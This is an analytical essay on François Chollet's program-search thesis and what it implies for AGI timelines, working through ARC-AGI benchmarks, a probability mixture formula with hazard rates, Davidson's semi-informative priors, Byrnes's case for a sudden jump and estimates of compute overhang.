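# Program search, AI timelines and sudden jumps in capability

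## The program-search thesis and the question it raises for timelines

According to the program-search thesis, general intelligence requires the ability to handle a new kind of situation by finding a short program that explains it from a handful of examples. The number of possible programs is enormous, and the thesis includes the claim that nobody has yet found an efficient way to search through them. The best-known defender of the thesis is François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for deep learning (the training of large neural networks, used in nearly all of today's AI).

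The thesis bears on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Many of these forecasts extend past growth in computing power, training data and test scores to estimate when they will reach some level that stands for AGI. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, these trends may be a poor guide to its date, because they do not show when someone will have that idea.

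AGI has no agreed definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs benchmarks and competitions, defines it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Others mean a system that can do most paid work. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. The foundation called the model's results a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. A large enough stock of ready-made skills might meet a definition based on paid work but could not meet the foundation's, which concerns learning, so the thesis matters more for forecasts that use the foundation's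 definition.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The program-search thesis grew out of a criticism of how AI researchers measure intelligence. They have usually compared machines with people by skill at some task, such as chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that a program with enough hand-written knowledge or practice games will play well, regardless of its ability to learn anything else. Skill is fair evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, but the same inference fails for a machine.

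Chollet instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with corrections for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets on the task. Generalization difficulty is roughly how much the situations in the test differ from those in practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither could have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

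The formal version distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, which everyday talk treats as one thing. The intelligent system receives training situations and produces the skill program, which then responds to new situations on its own. For a game-playing AI, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. On this account, all the intelligence is in the process that produces the program. In an October 2024 talk, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) compared the two to a road-building company and a road network, which serves only the places it already connects. (Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, is the foundation's other founder.)

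Whether machines learn less efficiently than people depends on how you count prior knowledge and experience. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out in November 2026 that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while developers of self-driving cars have billions of hours of data. A reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. On Chollet's definition the reader has a point, since those years count as priors or experience, and nobody knows how to quantify them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical reading of Chollet's paper, is sceptical that anyone can measure generalization at all, and Chollet himself listed the lack of such a measure among the weaknesses of his own benchmark. His definition gives research a direction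 but is still too rough for precise measurement.

In a June 2024 interview (Patel, *Francois Chollet*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why a large enough store of skills would not be sufficient, since a model that has seen everything during training never meets anything new. Chollet answered that the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day, so no training set can cover everything that will come up. An insect can live on fixed behavioural programs because its surroundings are predictable enough, but people cannot, and in his view that is why general intelligence evolved. This is a good argument that some learning on the spot is necessary, but it does not settle how much of it useful work requires.

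Chollet also divides abstraction, the step from particular cases to a general rule, into two kinds. Value-centric abstraction compares things by how close they are on a continuous scale, and it underlies perception and intuition. Program-centric abstraction compares the structure of procedures, as a software engineer does when noticing that two pieces of code share the same steps. For example, a system can add by storing many sums and estimating the ones in between, or by storing the procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying, which gives the exact answer for any numbers.

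In the 2024 talk, Chollet judged that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, are very good at the value-centric kind and poorly suited to the program-centric kind. One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Language models could decode messages with commonly used shifts but failed on unusual ones, which suggested that they were recalling worked examples. A few selected failures are not strong evidence about a whole technology, and these are two years old. The foundation's position has since changed. *ARC-AGI-3* credits reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems for which they have no ready method. Its remaining, narrower criticism is that these models perform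 much worse when they lack broad knowledge of the field or their answers can't be checked exactly.

### Why search is the obstacle

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification, often a few pairs of example inputs and outputs. Chollet sketched how it might solve visual puzzles. A researcher first writes a small programming language whose basic operations, or primitives, suit the puzzles, such as rotating a shape, changing its colour or counting objects. The synthesizer combines primitives into candidate programs and runs each on the examples. It keeps the programs that give the right output for every example, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood, and applies the best few to the new input.

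Program search is hard because there are so many candidates. With 100 primitives and programs 10 steps long, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would take about three million years to try them all. One a thousand times faster would still take about three thousand years.

If a guide uses the partly built program to narrow each step to 5 plausible choices, the number of candidates falls to 5 to the power 10, about 10^7, and the same computer finishes in ten seconds. Chess players work this way, using intuition built up over many games to choose the few lines of play they calculate move by move. In the talk with Knoop, Chollet proposed using deep learning for the intuition and discrete search for the calculation.

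*DreamCoder* (2020), a system that learns to write programs, shows another way to make the search easier. The difficulty of its search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. DreamCoder reduces both by alternating between solving tasks and "sleep" phases, in which it adds useful subroutines to a library and trains a neural network to guide the next round of search. If the library doubles the 100 primitives to 200 and the new routines shorten the 10-step program to 5 steps, there are about 3 × 10^11 candidates, which even the unguided computer can get through in under four days.

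A guide also has to include the correct step among its 5 choices. If it does so 95 percent of the time, the correct 10-step program survives the pruning about 60 percent of the time, which is tolerable. If it does so only half the time, the program survives about once in a thousand tries. Unfamiliar problems are a particular difficulty, because a guide trained on one kind of problem may prune away the steps that another kind needs. The "efficient program search" that the thesis requires means having such a guide that works in any domain, including domains nobody prepared it for.

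A language model can partly guide the search. Knoop described an experiment in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked every one against the examples. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop estimated that, at that rate, beating the benchmark would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. A large data centre could manage that, but a person looking at the same puzzle sees two or three possible rules and checks those.

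A program that fits the examples can also be the wrong one. Many programs will fit three examples, and most of them will give the wrong answer on a fourth. Preferring short programs helps, since a short program has less room to encode coincidences in the examples. But Chollet did not expect the shortest program that fits to be reliably the right one, so a good search needs some estimate of how likely each program is, as well as how short it is.

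### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

ARC-AGI, from "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", is the series of puzzle benchmarks that Chollet began in 2019 to test how well a system learns new tasks from little experience. A puzzle in the first version shows about three pairs of small coloured input and output grids, and the solver must infer the rule and draw the exact output for a new input. In one puzzle, a diagonal line has to bounce off a red obstacle. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which keeps the format but combines several interacting rules in each puzzle. Its designers chose puzzles that resist brute-force program search. In one, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit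 each into the hole that matches it. The third version, from March 2026, replaces the static grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score on each level is a strong human tester's number of actions divided by the player's, then squared, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as the tester earns 1 percent.

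Chollet said the original set was best understood as a program synthesis benchmark. He speculated that a machine able to solve it at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from demonstrations, but warned that this might prove entirely wrong, as did the 1970s hope that progress in chess would carry over to thinking in general.

### A strong form and a weak form

People who accept that machines need efficient program search can still disagree about how it will be achieved. The strong form of the thesis says it needs a method outside the current line of large language models. The weak form says only that the search is necessary, and accepts any method that achieves it, including language models.

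A system that satisfied the strong form of the thesis would have program search at its core. Given three examples from chemistry, or from a newly invented game, it would find the underlying rule in seconds, where language models of any size had failed. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a small system of this type called AlexNot. It contains no neural network and uses evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, taking about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. AlexNot is far from working in every domain, and pairing it with a neural system gave a better result than using it alone.

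GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for the weak form. ARC Prize found that while playing the third benchmark's games, the model kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to follow in what order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols, and then checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. If a language model could do this in any domain, the weak form would be right about what intelligence needs, a language model would already have met that need, and the strong form would be false. But these games have fixed rules and definite goals, so it is unclear how far the ability extends.

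The two forms differ on whether scaling alone can produce AGI. Scaling alone means progress from more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), with no new kind of learning algorithm. The strong form rules out reaching AGI this way, while the weak form allows it, because a large enough model might acquire program search during ordinary training. Reasoning models fall in between. OpenAI's o1, the first of them, added a new training method and a period of step-by-step work before each answer to an otherwise familiar kind of model. This went beyond scaling alone but was still a development of language models. Patel had raised this possibility with Chollet three months before o1 appeared, saying that many believers in scale agreed that models must adapt while they work on a problem, and expected to add the ability without much trouble. Chollet replied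 that it was no technical detail and that "it is everything". By then the two camps disagreed less about whether models needed this ability than about how hard it would be to add.

If AGI requires a method that nobody has found, spending more on scaling may not produce it, which argues for a later date. But someone could find a single algorithm in any year, and it might produce a discontinuity, an advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate on the same measure. If a score had been rising by 2 points a year and one new method added 20 at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Knoop and Chollet raised both ideas in a 2024 talk. Chollet said that scaling the current approach could not produce machines that build their own models of new situations, and that AGI would still be a very long way off after that problem was solved. Knoop told the audience that one of them might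 be able to solve it. Does a missing algorithm make AGI later, or does it make the date less predictable?

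## Later or less predictable: the argument in probabilities

*LLMs won't lead to AGI* (tobycrisford, 2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after Patel's interview with Chollet, pointed out that Chollet's view could put AGI further off, or leave it one clever idea away if the world already had enough computing power and data. In the comments, tobycrisford granted that the view may make AGI later on average, but thought it also raises the variance, meaning the spread of dates that a forecaster has to take seriously. On a pure scaling view, chips and data limit the speed of progress, whereas nothing comparable limits how quickly someone can have an idea.

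This is a claim about probability distributions, and writing the distributions down shows that it is about half right.

### Three ways for the thesis to be true

If general intelligence requires efficient program search, the date of AGI depends on who finds a way to do it, and how.

The idea may be so hard that nobody works it out for decades. In this late branch, AGI doesn't arrive until somebody does, however much language models improve in the meantime.

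In the sudden branch, somebody has the idea soon and everything else is ready for it. Chollet seems to think the missing piece could be small. Summify's *François Chollet* reports him as saying that AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge, though this is a machine-written summary of a 2026 interview and so a shaky source. A few people could write a program of that size. The next section covers whether it would run at full strength at once on existing hardware (a compute overhang).

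There is also a gradual branch, in which the existing laboratories would absorb program search a piece at a time, through better training, step-by-step reasoning and tools that let a model write and test code. The weak form of the thesis would then be true, and AGI would still arrive roughly when the trend lines indicate. Chollet has resisted this reading, arguing in a talk summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* that much of the apparent progress on language models' weak points came from human annotators applying superficial, brittle fixes, which takes a lot of labour and does not scale. But he was impressed by o3, the successor to o1. In a statement of December 2024 that Willison (2024) reproduced, he called it a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that it adapted to novel tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. This advance came from an existing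 laboratory's existing line of models, which fits the gradual branch, though "step-function" implies a sudden jump.

So someone can accept the thesis and have no reason to change their forecast. The date of AGI departs from the trend only in the late and sudden branches, where AGI can't be built until someone finds a separate idea.

### The mixture formula

A forecaster who does not know which branch is the real one can average them, weighting each by how likely it seems. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risks, recommends much the same for disagreement among experts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks one could do a lot worse than to mix the distributions of three forecasters with very different medians, since each of the three may be the one who sees the matter clearly. For the program-search thesis the average is

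P(AGI by t) = (1 − p) S(t) + p [1 − (1 − h)^t]

Here t is the number of years from now, and S(t) is the chance of AGI by then if present methods are enough. The credence in the thesis is p, and h is the hazard rate, the chance per year that somebody finds the missing idea, given that nobody has found it yet. The term in square brackets is the chance that somebody finds the idea within t years. If h is 5 percent, the chance of four years passing without it is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81 percent, so the chance of finding it in that time is 19 percent. For the moment, the formula assumes that AGI arrives as soon as the idea is found.

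The gradual branch belongs under S because it follows the trend's dates, so strictly p covers only the case where AGI can't arrive until someone has a separate idea. A forecaster who gives the weak form 50 percent, but assigns 20 of those percentage points to the laboratories getting there by steps, should set p at 30 percent. The late and sudden branches share the other term, and the balance between them depends on h.

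As an illustration, let S be 50 percent in 4 years and 80 percent in 9, and let p be 30 percent. If h is 5 percent, the chance of AGI is about 41 percent in 4 years and 67 percent in 9, so the thesis makes the forecast later. If h is 20 percent, the chance is about 53 percent in 4 years and 82 percent in 9, so the thesis makes the forecast slightly earlier.

The break-even point is where a missing idea is as likely to arrive by a given year as AGI would be on the trend. For the 4-year figure, that means solving 1 − (1 − h)^4 = 0.5, which gives an h of 15.9 percent. The 9-year figure gives 16.4 percent. The program-search thesis therefore lengthens these timelines if h is below about 16 percent a year and shortens them if h is higher. The break-even point doesn't depend on p, so how strongly you believe the thesis determines how far your forecast moves, while the direction depends only on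 h and how fast S was. With a slower S, say 50 percent in 20 years, the break-even h is only about 3.4 percent a year.

The values for S are invented, but they are close to a real forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster with short timelines, gives 2030 as his median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Forethought's breakdown of his distribution, the chance that it arrives before early 2037 is about 76 percent. But his published numbers shouldn't go straight into the formula, because S is supposed to exclude the possibility that something is missing. He leaves a 10 percent chance that such AI comes more than about 25 years from now, and some of that presumably reflects this possibility. Suppose a published forecast of 50 percent within 4 years already includes a 20 percent credence in a missing idea, with h at 5 percent. Then S is about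 58 percent, and raising p from 20 to 30 percent lowers the forecast to 46 percent. Using the published 50 percent as S would lower it to 41 percent, because that counts the same doubt twice.

If S is a steady 16 percent chance per year, which reproduces the figures above almost exactly, then on S alone the median wait is 4 years, with a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 13. Mixing in the thesis at 30 percent, with h at 5 percent, raises the median only to about 5.4 years, but there is now a 10 percent chance of waiting more than about 24. With h at 20 percent, the distribution gets slightly narrower instead. So the thesis widens the spread when the idea is hard to find, and nearly all of the widening is on the late side. The forum post's two effects, a later date and a higher variance, are mostly one effect, since both come from a low h.

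The post's argument about warning is better supported. On the scaling view, a forecaster can watch the trend approach its target, and the estimate should become more precise as it does. In the formula, the chance that someone finds a missing idea next year is the same whether the discovery is one year away or thirty, so watching the trend would give a forecaster no warning of it. That makes AGI less predictable even when the range of dates is no wider.

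### From the idea to a working system

Once the idea arrives, somebody still has to turn it into a working system by applying it to large problems, fixing what breaks and perhaps training something expensive with it. If this takes d years, the idea must arrive by year t − d for AGI to arrive by year t, and the bracket becomes 1 − (1 − h)^(t − d), or zero for any t less than d. With the same illustrative S and p, the mixture comes out as follows. Without the thesis, the figures would be 50 percent in year 4 and 80 percent in year 9.

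| Delay after the idea | h = 5%, by year 4 | h = 5%, by year 9 | h = 20%, by year 4 | h = 20%, by year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 67% | 53% | 82% |
| 2 years | 38% | 65% | 46% | 80% |
| 5 years | 35% | 62% | 35% | 74% |

A two-year delay cancels the shortening effect of a 20 percent hazard. The break-even hazard rises from 16 percent to about 29 percent for the 4-year forecast and 21 percent for the 9-year one. With a five-year delay, no value of h makes the thesis shorten the 4-year forecast, because the idea would have to exist already.

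A delay of five years is a plausible guess. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. In 2024 Chollet himself said that AGI would still be a very long way off after machines could model new situations for themselves, which implies a delay at least as long. Those who expect a sudden arrival have to believe that the delay will be short this time, and their argument for that depends on the compute overhang.

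### Where a hazard rate can come from

Nobody has measured h, so a forecaster should work out the chance of the idea arriving under each plausible value of h and then average those chances. If the forecaster thinks that 1 percent and 20 percent are equally likely, this gives a 48 percent chance that the idea arrives within 9 years. Averaging the two values of h first, to get 10.5 percent, would wrongly give 63 percent. The forecaster should also lower the estimate of h with every year that passes without the idea, because a run of failures is more likely if h is low.

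The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this in his rule of succession. The rule first treats every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field had gone 64 years without success by 2020, counting from the Dartmouth conference that founded it in 1956. That gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

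Davidson did not believe the answer. Applied from the start of AI research, the same rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance in the first ten, which is more than anyone should have expected of so ambitious a project. The rule is also sensitive to trivial choices, such as how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises from 91 to 99 percent.

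His remedy was to base the chance of success in the first year on the record of comparable efforts, then lower it after each failure. In the version of the model he preferred, a first-year chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. Together with an assumption about how firmly to hold the starting estimate, this gives what he called a semi-informative prior. It uses some outside knowledge about how long hard projects take, but nothing about how close AI now is to the goal.

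Davidson looked at several groups of cases to choose N. He listed 11 big advances that serious scientific fields had set out to make, and they had taken a median of 75 years. Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1 in 130. He called all of these arguments weak. His central choice was 1 in 300, and he thought anything above 1 in 50 would be difficult to justify. If the hazard starts at 1 in 300 in 1956, 70 years without success lower it to 1 in 370, or 0.27 percent, in 2026.

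That is a sixtieth of the break-even rate. But 1956 may be the wrong year to start from, since hardly anybody was looking for this particular idea then. The table below uses four start dates: 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference; 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, according to Davidson; 2019, when Chollet published his definition of intelligence; and 2024, when he and Knoop founded the company Ndea to develop program synthesis.

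| Start of the search | Failed years by 2026 | h by Laplace's rule | h if the first year's chance was 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 2000 | 26 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 2019 | 7 | 11% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 2 | 25% | 1.9% |

Under Laplace's rule, h depends heavily on the start date. A 2024 start puts h well above the break-even point, so the thesis becomes a reason to expect AGI sooner, but only because nobody has had time to fail. With a first-year chance that Davidson would accept, the start date hardly matters and h stays below 2 percent. When h is 2 percent, the illustrative mixture gives about 37 percent in 4 years and 61 percent in 9.

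A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the idea of a first-year chance useless, arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial and that such a trial would tell us nothing about later ones. Davidson defends the idea by saying that the trials are only a way to describe a spread of beliefs about the total effort AGI needs. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 50% chance that the project succeeds within 299 years. One can disagree with that estimate without assuming that anything special happened in 1956.

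A better objection here is that Davidson was estimating the chance of AGI as a whole, while the thesis concerns one missing part. He did examine models in which several steps must happen in sequence. In these, the yearly chance of success starts very low, climbs to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, their results came within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they leave open how many steps remain, and there may be only one. A believer in the sudden branch claims to know that only one step remains. If that is right, h should be higher than the values in the table's right-hand column, perhaps much higher. But the claim needs evidence from AI itself, which counting failed years cannot provide. Even then, a well-defined open problem with one step left resembles a mathematical conjecture, and conjectures are resolved at a rate of about 0.6 percent a year.

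### Years, researchers or computing power

Counting calendar years treats 1965 and 2025 as equal chances to find the idea, although far more people were working on AI in 2025. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computing power used for the largest training run. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power. Averaging the three and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible gave him 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. The highest estimate he tabulated, which combined computing power with a late start and a high first-year chance, was 28 percent, or only about 2 percent a year if spread evenly over the 16 years.

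Researcher-years are a better unit for this argument than computing power. Davidson used computing power to explore the hypothesis that bigger training runs drive progress towards AGI, but people who believe an idea is missing reject that hypothesis. More chips help researchers test ideas faster, but doubling the largest training run does not double the number of people looking for a different approach.

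Accounting for growth in the number of people interested in AGI can also give much higher values of h. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's posting of Davidson's introduction, proposed treating oneself as a random member of the group of people who will ever take an interest in when AGI arrives. If that group grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half its members live during the last doubling, so there is an even chance that AGI is at most one doubling away. At 11 percent growth a year, a doubling takes under 7 years, and h is about 10 percent. But anyone could have made the same argument at any earlier point in the growth and predicted the same short wait, without knowing anything about AI.

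### Should more effort and AI assistance raise h?

The search for new ideas in AI has more people, more money and better tools than it had when Davidson wrote, so h should probably rise. How much it rises depends on the returns to effort. If each researcher has an independent chance of finding the idea, h grows in proportion to their number. If ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the obvious ones, as Davidson assumed, each equal percentage increase in total effort gives the same chance of success. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year over two decades, and he took a typical field of research to grow by 4.3 percent a year. He therefore counted a year of AI research as about two and a half ordinary years. Yet with his central inputs the chance of AGI by 2036 less than doubled, from 4.2 to 7.9 percent, because the past years of failure also counted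 for more.

Much of the growth also goes elsewhere. *Ndea*, a company profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists a team of 15 people. When the company launched, Chollet claimed "a small but real chance of achieving a breakthrough", according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. Summify gives his estimate as around 10 to 15 percent, with no clear deadline. If he meant within ten years, the company adds between 1 and 1.6 percent a year to h, by its own founder's estimate. Reaching the break-even rate would take roughly ten to twenty such teams, each with an independent chance of success.

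Extra money could even lower h for a time. Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set AGI back by 5 to 10 years, in part because leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research. He was not a neutral judge, but the mechanism is plausible, because a researcher who would have tried something unusual can now earn far more by improving language models.

AI assistance is the best argument for a much higher h. Benjamin Todd and Ryan Greenblatt wrote about it in 2026, in essays listed by 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In his title, Todd warns that AI-driven feedback loops could make things "very crazy very fast". Greenblatt writes in his that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos, a model from Anthropic, had actually made the company's employees four times as productive. Producing four times as much code would not necessarily meet that condition,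 because people can do so without learning anything four times as fast. In a July 2026 interview for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord considered AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous but also thought that it might not work.

Suppose research on the missing idea became four times as productive tomorrow and stayed that way. With independent chances, an h of 5 percent a year would rise to about 19 percent, which is above the break-even rate, and the illustrative mixture would give 52 percent in 4 years. On Davidson's assumption about returns, with effort growing at 11 percent a year, the gain is largest at first and then fades. The next four years would be equivalent to about eleven years at the old pace, or an h of about 13 percent, and the mixture would give 48 percent. Even with a speed-up this large, the answer depends on whether ideas get harder to find. If h starts at 2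 percent, it stays well below the break-even rate on either assumption.

Another difficulty is that p and h are not independent. The bracket in the formula describes a world where language models lack something essential for dealing with unfamiliar problems, and inventing a new kind of learning algorithm is such a problem. In that world, models should help least with this invention, which is the most important step. They could still help a great deal with the rest. Current models do best where they can check an answer exactly, and they can check exactly whether a program-search method solves a set of test problems. They could therefore write and test thousands of variants that no human team would have time for. This might be enough if the missing idea is a new combination of known parts, but it would help less if the idea needs a concept that nobody has yet.

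If models turn out to be good at finding deep new ideas, the strong form of the thesis becomes much harder to believe, and p should fall. A forecaster therefore cannot base a high p on the models' weakness at new problems while basing a high h on their strength as researchers. The formula uses the value of h for a world where the thesis is true, and in that world the multiplier for AI assistance should be smaller than the productivity of programmers would suggest.

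## Would one idea be enough? The arguments about a sudden jump

Finding the missing idea would cause a sudden jump only if several other things were also true. The idea would have to supply most of what AI lacks, so that many more ideas weren't needed. It would have to run well on existing hardware and need little new data or engineering. The resulting system would also have to be far ahead of whatever people already used. If any of these conditions failed, AGI would take longer to follow the idea, or the advance would come in smaller steps.

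### The case from the human brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, published a detailed argument in June 2025 that all of these conditions hold. He writes about brain-like learning, in which an AI learns through reward and planning the way he thinks human brains do, and not about program search. But he shares the strong form's main premise, that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and his argument is a good guide to what someone who believes in the sudden branch has to show.

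Byrnes expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue on their own, however much developers add to them. People can do this with no help from any other kind of mind. He states this expectation as a belief and doesn't defend it. In a February 2026 interview, he admitted that the models had become more capable than he would have guessed. He had also stopped predicting a "plateau", because they might go on improving in many respects. He still thought they could not keep building new concepts on top of earlier ones, as humanity has since prehistory, with nobody supplying the knowledge from outside.

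Byrnes then argues that the brain is evidence that a better algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he takes it to be one general learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to alter the design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet the same design enabled humans to develop farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which researchers haven't found yet because it is hard to discover, like some mathematical proofs that look simple afterwards but took a great deal of work. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare.

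His figures for computing power are very low. He guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need about one consumer gaming graphics chip, and that training it from scratch will take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for a couple of weeks.

He also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress built around language models.

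The gap between these two figures comes mostly from how the systems learn. A language model begins by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but naturally limits it to what humans know. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes says that most of the work lies in bringing such a program up to the level of a skilled player, and that a little more work makes it better than any human. Developers could then speed the new AI up, enlarge it and run many copies. He therefore estimates that superintelligence would arrive zero to two years after the time when the method still seems irrelevant, even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

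A sudden jump need not come soon. Byrnes puts the new kind of AI "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If his median is the middle of that range, 15 years, the hazard rate is about 4.5 percent a year, far below the illustrative forecast's break-even rate of about 16 percent. On these numbers, the idea would make AGI arrive more abruptly and later than a forecaster with short timelines expects.

### One idea or twenty

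The brain shows that an efficient learner can exist and that a fairly compact set of instructions can build one. It is weaker evidence that the design depends on a single idea. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each useful when it appears. The brain might therefore combine, say, 20 separate innovations, which would fit easily into the genome. Researchers who had found a few of them might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and might need many more years to find the rest.

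The forecast depends heavily on how many ideas are needed. Suppose the hazard rate h is 20 percent a year for each idea, and researchers must find the ideas in order, at most one a year. The chance of finding them all within 9 years is 87 percent if one idea is needed, 26 percent if three are needed and 2 percent if five are needed. If researchers can look for all five at the same time, the chance for five rises to 49 percent. A forecaster who assumes one idea with a high hazard rate, when several are needed, will predict a date that is far too early.

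Byrnes replied that a half-finished version would do only things that language models can already do. Nobody would find it impressive until it was nearly complete, so the time between the first impressive results and the finished version would still be short. Another commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

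This is a fair point, and it means that a sudden jump could depend on several ideas, though the last would have to add much more than the earlier ones did. The earlier ideas would still take time to find, and it is hard to see how anyone could know in advance that the next idea will be the last.

Only some of Byrnes's argument carries over to program search. The brain is evidence that something compact can learn efficiently, but not that it learns by searching for programs. Byrnes also expects a "neuroscience overhang", in which researchers would quickly fill in the details from some 100,000 existing papers on the brain once somebody understood the outline. Program-search researchers would get little from those papers. According to Summify, Chollet takes inspiration from human intelligence but wants to find its basic principles and build a system around them, without reproducing the biology.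 The advantages of copying and speed do carry over, since they apply to any working software.

The single-idea view has some support in program search, where DreamCoder already had many of the parts but lacked breadth. If one training method could produce a guide for every domain, that method might be the whole missing idea. But progress will come domain by domain if each domain needs its own guide, built up from many solved problems.

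### How much hardware is waiting

The usual way to estimate a compute overhang is to compare the computing power of the chips already in place with that of the brain. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed methods for estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). By counting the signals that pass between neurons, he arrived at roughly 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21.

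An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. The table uses that total as a stand-in for the computation needed for training.

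| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Time on 10 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | Brains that 15 million H100s could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 12 days | under 2 minutes | 1.5 billion |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 3 years | 3 hours | 15 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 320 years | 12 days | 150,000 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 3 million years | 320 years | 15 |

Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of peak speed, and nobody could split a lifetime of learning into parallel parts well enough to finish it in two minutes. These corrections are small compared with the differences between the rows. Across Carlsmith's range, from 10^13 to 10^17, the number of artificial minds that could appear overnight falls from 1.5 billion to 150,000. At 10^21 there is practically no overhang.

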